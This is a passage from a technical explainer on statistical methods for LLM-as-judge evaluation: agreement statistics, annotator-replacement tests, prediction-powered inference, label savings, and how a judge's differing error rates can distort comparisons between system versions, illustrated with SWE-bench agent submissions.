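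Merging categories can also change the result. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared two judges with a person who had marked 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. When "incomplete" counted as "correct", Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the person 84.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83.9%. Under the stricter count, agreement fell to 54.2% and 68.7%. The team should choose the categories before it sees the numbers, and publish the full table of judge verdicts against expert verdicts so that readers can calculate any statistic they need.

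### Why high agreement can produce false findings

Researchers often report a kappa above about 0.6, call it "substantial agreement" and then run significance tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no true difference between conditions, so a sound test at the usual threshold would report a difference in 5% of comparisons. On five-point rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect, and the rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

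This happens because a significance test compares a difference with the random noise around it. Suppose experts would give two assistants the same average score, individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and a judge grades 300 answers from each assistant. The judge matches the experts' scores except that it adds 0.15 points to one assistant's answers, perhaps because they are longer. Its scores still have a correlation of about 0.99 with the experts' scores. The standard error of the difference is about 0.05 points, so the bias is about three standard errors and the test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

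Now suppose that a second judge has the same bias but is so erratic that its correlation with the experts is only 0.5. The standard error doubles, and the p-value rises to about 0.13. The worse judge avoids the false finding because its noise drowns out its bias. With enough answers, though, either judge would mislead the team. (A bias that raises both assistants' scores equally would cancel out.)

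The 37% depends on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations, so it isn't an estimate for judges in general. In the runs without bias, the rate stayed at 5% regardless of the level of agreement. The simulations do show that high agreement doesn't guarantee trustworthy comparisons.

Arawjo also shows the failure with real data. Six models from six providers scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. On 30 random essays per topic, these averages agreed with trained human raters at a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66. The raw model scores differed significantly across the topics (p = 0.0002) and between three of the six pairs of topics. The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference across topics (p = 0.47). The models overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance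 learning by 0.06.

Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case isn't evidence of how often published findings are wrong. The imagined researcher had drawn the sample at random, hidden the topics from the raters and tuned the judges on separate essays, but these precautions didn't protect the result because the analysis ignored the errors found in the labelled sample. Arawjo recommends using the human labels to correct every comparison, however high the agreement.

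### Tests for replacing a human annotator

No value of kappa settles whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon and colleagues proposed a direct comparison, the Alternative Annotator Test, which works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items, and the judge labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and, on each item, compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining people.
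3. The researcher counts the items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and those on which the person did at least as well as the judge.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of the judge. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and adjusts for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

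The allowance is generous enough that, with three experts and 100 items, a judge could pass despite doing worse than each expert on 18 items, better on 10 and equally well on 72. The size of the allowance also largely determines whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues set it above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and when they set it below 0.05, almost none did. A team should therefore fix the allowance in advance and justify it by how serious a mistake would be.

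Large projects rarely have the same people label every item. Omar and colleagues found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet that requirement, and designed a test that needs only three or more human labels per item, whoever gave them:

1. A program resamples the items at random and draws three human labels for each.
2. It makes a second panel by swapping one of the three labels for the judge's.
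3. It calculates the agreement within each panel, using a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does.
4. It allows the mixed panel 10% more disagreement than the human one. If the people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.56.
5. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowance in more than 95% of the repetitions.

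In simulations with 100 items, the test passed 88% of the judges more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. Omar and colleagues also tried the test on 45 combinations of model and prompting method, using images with independently known labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

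Across all 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings. The number rises to 95 if each judge can use whichever prompting method worked best, but that gives a judge up to five attempts on the same items. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed the test for sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed it for persuasiveness or hate speech.

A pass justifies using the judge on that task as one more annotator of the kind already in the pool. The labels may still be wrong, because neither test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the human annotators. A pass also means little when the human annotators barely agree with each other. In the simulations, even a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

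A judge can also pass because nearly all the items have the same label. Mistral-v3, a small open model, was the only judge to pass the Alternative Annotator Test on the factual consistency of summaries. People had given 89% of those summaries the top score, and Mistral gave top scores at a similar rate. Its correlation with the human scores was just 0.12 over the whole dataset, which also covered three other criteria. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a team that wants to catch bad summaries should use it.

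A judge that has passed the newer test can still produce the false findings in Arawjo's simulations, so Calderon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers can confidently rely on it. The test replaces one label in three and leaves two people on the panel, whereas a team that adopts the judge usually replaces everyone. The quirks of several people partly cancel out, but a single judge's quirks affect every item.

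### Panels of judges

An obvious response is to use several judges and average their verdicts. This works to the extent that they make different mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, then m judges are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 and 32 are worth 2.4. No number of them is worth more than 2.5, because averaging never removes the part of the error that they share.

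*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 LLM judges with human labellers on three tasks about whether one sentence supports another or which explanation is more plausible. Each task had 1,000 items, and 100 people had labelled every item. The panel was used to reproduce how those 100 people split between the options. It was about as accurate as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tasks. On a simpler measure, whether each judge matched the most common human answer, the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add the equivalent of at most about a tenth of a person.

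Choosing judges that make different mistakes helps a panel more than adding more judges. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with weaker models that made different mistakes, which raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains are small and come from searching through many panels on the same items, so a team should confirm its choice on new items.

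Shared errors also mean that agreement between judges doesn't show their verdicts are right. As one of its checks, *AMA-Bench* compared its main judge with four other models. The judge agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the answers, so swapping one for the other would change few verdicts. But the average of Arawjo's six models still produced a false finding, even though the models came from different providers.

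### Reference labels that a model generated

A labelled sample has the same weakness when a model wrote the labels. Random mistakes in the labels make a good judge look worse, but mistakes that the judge shares with the labelling model can make a poor judge look perfect. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the judge and the labelling model both accept the same eight of them and make no other mistakes. Measured against those labels, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 1, but its true specificity is 0.6.

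Wahi discloses that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the other 39 because there would otherwise have been no benchmark. The 51.9% agreement is therefore agreement with another model for most of the set.

The 15 human-scored directories can't show how good the other 39 labels are either, because Wahi used them to tune the model that wrote those labels. Nobody had tested that model on directories outside the tuning set. Holding out five of the 15 would have allowed at least a rough check against human scores.

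Processing can also introduce errors into human labels. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels and marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular string was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses lost credit as a result. Agreement statistics would have counted the faulty labels as errors by the agent or the judge. To find such faults, someone has to read the cases where the readout and the label disagree, along with the reviewer's original comments.

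## Correcting a readout with a small number of real measurements

A team can use a labelled sample both to test a judge and to remove the judge's average error from the reported score, even if the judge does not improve.

In the running example, the pharmacists grade a random 100 of the 1,000 answers, and the judge accepts 66% of the other 900. Suppose the verdicts on the 100 answers look like this:

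| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists accept | 55 | 6 | 61 |
| Pharmacists reject | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The company could ignore the judge and report the pharmacists' 61%. That figure has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 4.9 points. A correction is worthwhile only if it gives a smaller standard error.

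### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The judged rate equals J times the true rate, plus one minus the specificity. Solving for the true rate gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / J

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6, and a judged rate of 66% gives a corrected rate of (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%.

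The company can only estimate the two error rates from the sample, though. Its estimates are 55/61 (0.90) for sensitivity and 26/39 (0.67) for specificity, and with these the formula gives 57.5%. If the judge had rejected just one more of the 39 wrong answers, 27 instead of 26, the result would have been 59.3%, almost two points higher.

The division by J causes this instability. It multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.7 when J is 0.6 and by 5 when J is 0.2. The formula can even produce impossible values. On average, this judge accepts at least 30% of any system's answers, so if it happens to accept only 28%, the estimated true rate is −3%. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0% and 100% for this reason. They give the variance as

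[r(1 − r)/N + (1 − t)² × spec(1 − spec)/n₀ + t² × sens(1 − sens)/n₁] / J²

where r is the judged rate, t is the true rate, N is the number of answers with only a readout, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the labelled sample. In the example, the standard error comes to 6.7 points, which is worse than the pharmacists' labels alone. Unlimited readouts would only lower it to 6.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated error rates.

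Lee and colleagues also calculated how accurate a judge must be for this correction to improve on using the labels alone. With unlimited readouts and equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 0.854. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only when the true rate is near 50%. At 0.9, it helps for true rates between about 17% and 83%.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly:

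estimate = mean readout on the unlabelled items + mean of (reference − readout) in the labelled sample

The judge accepts 66% of the unlabelled answers. In the labelled sample, its acceptance rate is seven points too high, so the corrected estimate is 66 − 7, or 59%. The same formula works for ratings and other numerical scores.

PPI is unbiased however badly the judge errs, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the set the team wants to report on. The judge's average error in the sample then differs from its average error in the whole set only by chance. PPI corrects the judge's score only against the pharmacists' labels, so any mistakes the pharmacists share remain in the result.

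The variance has two parts:

variance of the readouts / number of unlabelled items + variance of the errors / number of labelled items

With 900 unlabelled items, the first part is small. The second part is smaller than the variance of an estimate from the labels alone if the judge's errors vary less than the true verdicts do. In the example, the variance is about 0.18 for the errors and 0.24 for the true verdicts, so PPI lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 4.5 points.

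PPI is less precise than the labels alone when the same judge grades a stronger system. If 90% of the answers are correct, the variance of the true verdicts is only 0.09, while the variance of the judge's errors is still about 0.12. PPI then has a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 3.0 for the labels alone.

PPI also gives too narrow an interval when the judge matches every label in a small sample, because the formula then treats the judge as perfect. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each system's labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects. This widens the interval and leaves the correction the same on average.

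### Weighting the readout by its usefulness

PPI++, the tuned form of PPI, starts from the pharmacists' figure and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled mean + λ × (mean readout on unlabelled items − mean readout on labelled items)

The judge accepted 68% of the sample but only 66% of the remaining answers, so the sample was probably a little better than the rest and the 61% estimate a little too high. The weight λ determines how far to lower the estimate. When λ is 0, the judge has no effect, and when λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI.

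The best weight, λ, depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict correctness. In the sample, 81% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, compared with 19% of those it rejected, a difference of 0.62. Multiplying this by the unlabelled share of the answers, 0.9, gives a λ of 0.56. The corrected estimate is then 61 + 0.56 × (66 − 68), or 59.9%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
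|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' labels alone | 61.0% | 4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57.5% | 6.7 |
| PPI | 59.0% | 4.5 |
| PPI++ | 59.9% | 4.0 |

The estimates come from one imaginary sample, so how close each one falls to the true 60% is partly luck. The standard errors, which use the judge's true error rates, are a better way to compare the methods. Chen and colleagues prove that their order holds generally for pass-or-fail verdicts in large samples. PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve. Fiedler points out that when J is near zero, λ is too, and PPI++ falls back on the labelled mean. Rogan–Gladen has no such fallback, and in simulations by Chen and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of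 PPI++.

With few labels, the estimate of λ is itself noisy. Arawjo's software therefore pulls it towards a more stable value.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and kept a random 10% of the human votes as labels. They repeated this 1,000 times, calculating 90% intervals each time. For three of the six combinations of judge and rival, the uncorrected interval never contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 76 to 96 points wide.

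PPI++ clearly performed best here, but the judges may have added no information. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the usual formula gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points for that many votes without any judge. A correction can keep a poor judge from making the estimate worse, but it can't make the judge's verdicts informative, and these judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

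### When the labelled sample comes from a different set

Rogan–Gladen has one real advantage, which appears when a team reuses old labels. Suppose the company applies last month's 100 labels to this month's answers. The assistant has become worse, and only 40% of its answers are now correct, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The judge accepts 54% of the new answers. On average, the three methods give:

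- Rogan–Gladen: (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 40%
- PPI: 54% minus last month's average error of six points, or 48%
- PPI++: about 53%, because it starts from last month's labels

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They held the true rate at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. That method takes from the labelled set only how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, so the mix of correct and wrong answers there doesn't bias it. A team can therefore choose the mix to make the estimate more precise, for instance by including more correct answers when the judge accepts nearly everything.

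The assumption of fixed error rates often won't hold, although Lee and colleagues call it mild and realistic. Suppose the assistant got worse because customers started asking harder questions. Language models grade poorly when they can't answer the question themselves, so the judge would probably miss more mistakes too. If its specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.5, it would accept 66% of the new answers, the same share as last month. All three methods would then give 60% when the true figure was 40%.

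Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones. This helps only with differences the team has thought of. Chen and colleagues leave the problem of shifting data to future work.

A new random sample of labels solves the problem for every method, and PPI++ is then the best choice. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when a team can't get new labels but has evidence that the judge's error rates have stayed the same. (Its labels describe the judge, so a team could in principle reuse them for another system, while PPI++ needs labels for each one.)

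### Certifying that failures are rare

Sometimes a team only needs to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a judge's verdicts. If a system's failure rate is at or above the limit, the test is designed to certify it at most 5% of the time, or at most some other percentage the team chooses.

Suppose the company wants to certify that fewer than 10% of its assistant's answers are dangerous. Treating safe answers as successes, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 10% of the safe answers and 70% of the dangerous ones. The test has three steps:

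1. Convert the limit into a judged failure rate. If exactly 10% of the answers were dangerous, the judge would flag 0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 16% of all answers.
2. Lower this figure to allow for chance, both in the judge's verdicts and in the estimates of its error rates.
3. Certify the system if the judge flags fewer answers than this cut-off.

Say the judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 15.4% and the assistant would pass comfortably. But the company has to estimate them from 100 answers labelled by the pharmacists, who find three dangerous and 97 safe. The judge flagged two of the dangerous answers and ten of the safe ones. With only three dangerous answers, the company can't estimate precisely how often the judge catches them, so the allowance for chance is large and the cut-off drops to 9.5%. Even an assistant that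 gave no dangerous answers would probably fail, because the judge flags about 10% of safe ones.

The company can certify the assistant using the pharmacists' labels alone. If 10% of the answers were dangerous, a random sample of 100 would contain three or fewer dangerous ones less than 1% of the time.

A better judge can reverse this result. Feng and colleagues derive when their test is more likely than the labels alone to certify a system that deserves it. Safer systems require a better judge, because the labelled sample contains fewer failures from which to estimate how often the judge detects them. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test outperformed the labels alone when the judge was good. Tests based on PPI usually did better still, but no practical method matched a version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates.

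Feng and colleagues accept the lower power in return for seeing which of the judge's error rates is responsible. Their safety guarantee is also only approximate in finite samples, because the proven limit on false certification is the chosen 5% plus a term that vanishes only as samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. Failures are often rare when a team is certifying a safe system, so the team should begin with an exact test on the human labels.

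### How many labels a judge saves

The value of a readout depends on ρ, its correlation with the reference measurement. One can think of each true verdict as the best guess from the readout plus a remainder. The guess accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the true verdicts, and the remainder for 1 − ρ². With unlimited readouts, the team can average the guesses without any sampling error and needs labels only for the remainder. The variance of the estimate is then 1 − ρ² times what it would be with labels alone, so each label does the work of

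1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. This is a ceiling. If only n of N items have labels and the others have only readouts, the *effective sample size* is

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

For pass-or-fail verdicts, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write ρ² in terms of the judge's error rates:

ρ² = J² × t(1 − t) / (r(1 − r))

with t the true rate and r the judged rate, as before. In the example this is 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.2244, or about 0.385. The company's 100 labels among 1,000 answers therefore act like about 153. Adding millions of judged answers would only raise this to 163.

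The same judge saves less as the system improves:

| Truly correct answers | ρ² | 100 labels among 1,000 act like |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.39 | 153 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 148 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 128 |
| 97% | 0.10 | 110 |

Having to estimate the judge's error rates loses most of the information its verdicts could add. By the formulas of Shen and colleagues, the company's 100 labels and 900 verdicts are worth about 153 labels, but would be worth about 447 if it already knew the error rates exactly. Shen and colleagues try to recover some of the difference by restricting sensitivity and specificity to a plausible range estimated from the labelled sample. On data about toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the benefit of 10% more labels. A version that also grouped items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. But if the true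 error rates lie outside the range, the estimate can be biased, and collecting more data won't remove the bias, so PPI++ is the safer choice for a published score.

### The factor-of-two limit

A judge often has to grade a system that is better than it is. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a judge can at most double the effective number of real labels, provided its verdicts match the reference at least half the time but no more often than the system's answers are correct. The limit follows because ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under these conditions.

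An example shows why. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the judge misgrades 100, so that both rates are 90%. What the verdicts are worth depends on which answers the judge misgrades:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | ρ² | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| All accept wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Half of each kind | 0.20 | 125 |
| All reject correct answers | 0.44 | 180 |

In the top row, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts give the team no information. In the bottom row, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be correct as wrong. In general, if a share e of all answers is wrong and the judge rejects all of those plus an equal number of correct answers, ρ² is (1 − 2e) / (2(1 − e)), which is always below one half.

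Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ here, so switching to another unbiased method won't get around the limit. The proof assumes that scores are pass-or-fail, that the labeled items are a random sample, and that the method uses only the verdicts and not the content of the questions. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, the limit of two holds for PPI++ under a similar condition, but they don't prove that PPI++ is the best method.

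High agreement with experts isn't enough to make a judge useful. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts a random 95% of its answers will agree with the experts on 90.5% of them, and its estimate of the system's accuracy will be correct on average. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with whether each answer is right, so using them doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

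In practice, the savings are often smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum savings factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was below two, often well below, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was also below two when GPT-4 graded chatbot answers on the MT-Bench benchmark. Using the probabilities a judge assigned to each option, instead of its single choice, increased the savings in every case. With this method, the maximum factor slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge.

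The limit can rise when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be right more often than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

Suppose a system solves 30% of a set of hard programming problems, and a judge that can run the code has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Then ρ² is 0.78, and each real label can be worth up to 4.6 labels used without the judge. If the same judge graded a system that solved 97% of the problems, ρ² would be only 0.33 and each label would be worth at most 1.5. When a system fails this rarely, even a good judge makes more grading mistakes than there are failures to count. A team with a good judge can therefore save more labels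 by choosing harder tests.

### When a judge is worth using

Based on simulations of when these savings are large enough to matter, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, using the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.57 on average and 1.36 in the worst case. At 0.6, the average was about 2.3. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all below 0.2, because the worst-case gain at that level was only 6%. In the simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6, and a ρ² of 0.2 to about 0.43. Calculating ρ² is still better than relying on kappa, because ρ² directly determines the savings.

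These thresholds are sensible for small studies, but they don't account for the price of labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when unlabelled items are plentiful, the share of labels saved equals ρ². (For a comparison of two systems on the same inputs, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores.) A ρ² of 0.2 would save a fifth of the labels. That isn't worthwhile for a team with 30 labels, but a team that pays specialists to grade 5,000 answers could have them grade 1,000 fewer. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter. A judge that consistently scores worse answers higher can still save labels, because λ becomes negative.

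### Planning the two stages

A team can use the same formula to decide how many items to label. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the evaluation as a two-stage sample. The judge grades all N items, and experts then grade a random subset. If the team wants the precision of n* labels, solving Kim's variance equation gives the number it needs:

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

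When ρ² is 0.7, a team needs 65 labels to match the precision of 200 labels alone if the judge grades 2,000 items, and 93 if it grades 400. However many items the judge grades, the team needs at least n* × (1 − ρ²) labels, which is 60 here. With the pharmacists' judge and 1,000 answers, matching 200 labels would take 134 labels.

The team can also label more of the items on which the judge is unreliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan labels 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels, so the saving is around 7%. Across the cases Kim examined, it was never more than 13%. Kim compares the best plan with one that needs 195 labels, which overstates the saving because that plan puts most of its labels in the group where the judge is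 already good.

If the experts grade a larger share of some groups than others, the team must weight the labelled items when it calculates the judge's average error. An item counts as eight if the experts graded one in eight from its group, and as fifteen if they graded one in fifteen. The team sets these rates itself, so it knows the weights exactly, and the estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is poor.

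The main risk in planning is misjudging ρ², which has to be estimated from a pilot study or a similar judge. If a team plans for 0.7 and collects 65 labels among 2,000 items, but the true value is 0.5, those labels will give the precision of about 126 labels instead of 200. The estimate will still be unbiased, but its interval will be about a quarter wider than planned. A team that needs a certain precision should plan with a cautiously low ρ², or recalculate ρ² once the labels are in and have the experts grade another random batch if ρ² is too low.

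## Comparing systems when the readout errs differently on each

Teams often care less about a system's exact score than about whether a new version beats the old one. Even a fixed judge can distort this comparison, because its errors on the two versions cancel only in part, and only if it errs equally often on both.

### How a judge's errors enter a difference

Suppose it does err equally often. The judged rate is J times the true rate plus a constant, and the constant drops out when the team subtracts one version's judged rate from the other's:

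judged difference = J × true difference

The gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so the team loses only statistical power and needs more answers to tell the gap from noise.

*Differential error* is readout error whose rate depends on which system is being measured. To derive its effect, start with a judge that treats the new version's answers exactly as it treated the old version's, so that the equation above holds. Then switch to the error rates the judge really has on the new version. This moves the new version's judged rate by

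δ = p × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (change in false-acceptance rate)

where p is the new version's true rate and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (one minus the specificity). The result is

judged difference = J × true difference + δ

with J measured on the old version. The first term can only shrink the difference. The second can push it either way, and it reverses the sign if it points against the true difference and is larger than the first term. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, applies this decomposition, which epidemiologists have long used, to successive versions of AI agents.

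In an example from Schultzberg, a small drop in the judge's sensitivity makes an improvement look like a loss. A new version raises the true success rate from 63% to 65%, but the judge, whose J is 0.85, is three points less sensitive on outputs in the new version's style. The first term is 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points, and δ is 0.65 × −3, or −1.95 points, so the measured success rate falls by 0.25 points. Close versions are the most vulnerable to this reversal, because δ doesn't necessarily shrink when the true difference is small.

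By the same algebra, if neither error rate differs between the versions by more than three points, δ can't exceed three points, so a judged gap larger than that has the right sign, apart from sampling noise. But the team needs evidence that the error rates differ by no more than three points, and high overall accuracy doesn't provide it.

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then gave them one of several follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer, which combined rules with a language-model judge, flagged unsupported claims. It agreed with a reference rater on 92% of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt, though with so few responses per prompt, that spread could be chance. On 300 matched cases, the scorer found unsupported claims 9.3 percentage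 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. The reference rater found a difference of 2.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. In two other comparisons, the scorer and the reference rater agreed on the direction of the difference. The reference rater was also a language model, so the study measures disagreement between automatic raters rather than error relative to human judgment.

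### Borrowing a correction from the old version

A team that has labelled the old version's answers may want to reuse those labels for the new one. It takes the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old labels and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new version's judged rate. This undoes the shrinkage, but the correction divides by J, so it divides δ as well and leaves an error of

δ / J

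If δ is 3 points and J is 0.5, the error is 6 points. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far apart the versions are:

| True gain | Raw judged gain | Error | Gain with borrowed correction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 points | +2 | 8 points | +6 |
| 20 points | 13 points | −7 | 26 points | +6 |

The borrowed correction triples the error for the close pair and slightly reduces it for the distant one. Most releases are close pairs.

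A better estimator doesn't solve this problem. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ reuses labels from another system, it is unbiased only if it gives the judge a weight of 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The advantage of PPI++ comes entirely from having labels for the system being measured.

### When a weaker judge reverses the order

In the worst case, differential error reverses the whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own and every system under test is right wherever the judge is right.

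Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. System A answers those 800 and 50 others correctly, and system B answers those 800 and 100 others correctly, so their true scores are 85% and 90%. Both systems match the judge on the first 800 questions. On the other 200, the judge is wrong, so a system matches it only when it is also wrong, which happens 150 times for A and 100 times for B. The judge therefore scores A at 95% and B at 90%. It would score a perfect system at 80%, lower than either.

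Real systems don't meet these conditions exactly, but they come close enough to distort rankings, because better models tend to get right most of what weaker models get right. When Dorner and colleagues scored the ten best models on MMLU against Llama 3 70B's answers, which were right on 79% of the questions, the order changed substantially but didn't fully reverse.

They also work out how much agreement would guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with the reference on a share r of a system's answers, all its mistakes could go in one direction, so its score could be off by up to 1 − r. Two systems' scores could be off in opposite directions, which means that agreement alone settles their order only when their true scores differ by more than

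2 × (1 − r)

If a readout agrees with direct measurement on 95% of items for each system, its errors can shift the measured gap between two systems by up to ten points. Leading models often differ by one or two points. To guarantee the correct ranking of two systems that are two points apart, the readout would need more than 99% agreement on each.

This is a worst-case bound. Judges usually do better, and how much better depends on which comparisons they get wrong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* simulates judges that all pick the human-preferred answer in exactly 60% of comparisons. Those that made their mistakes on closely matched systems still ranked the systems well, while those that made them on systems far apart in quality ranked them badly. For *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of image generators, people corrected the judge's errors on 50 images from five generators. The top generator stayed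 first and none moved by more than one place, though 50 images are too few to conclude much about the full benchmark.

### Thirty-five coding agents and three judges

Li measured how much differential error matters for actual releases, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software, and passing the software's own tests counts as success. The submissions all used the same simple agent program with different models and settings, and Li used the same 250 problems for each. Their success rates ranged from 20% to 78%. Three judges read each problem and the agent's proposed code change, called a patch, and decided whether it solved the problem. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li reports it separately.

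| Judge | Failed patches accepted: median agent (range) | Working patches rejected: median agent | Average error in comparing versions | The same with a borrowed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% (7.5–95.0%) | 9.6% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% (9.5–90.0%) | 13.1% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% (2.0–69.0%) | 22.2% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

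The judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents. Li compared patches that had failed on the same problem, so harder problems don't explain this. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its false acceptance rate averaged 0.82, and the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches, but that increase was smaller, so J fell as agents improved. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another agent program, OpenHands, on the same problems. The data don't establish why, but an obvious explanation is that better agents write more plausible failures.

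Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before reading any verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 release decisions, each classed as better, worse or inconclusive. In 11 of the 60, the decision based on the judge differed from the one based on tests. Eight of these were improvements found only with the judge, and three were improvements found only with the tests. For one update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate on tests fell by 0.4 points, but it rose by 8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 when judged by GPT-6 Sol.

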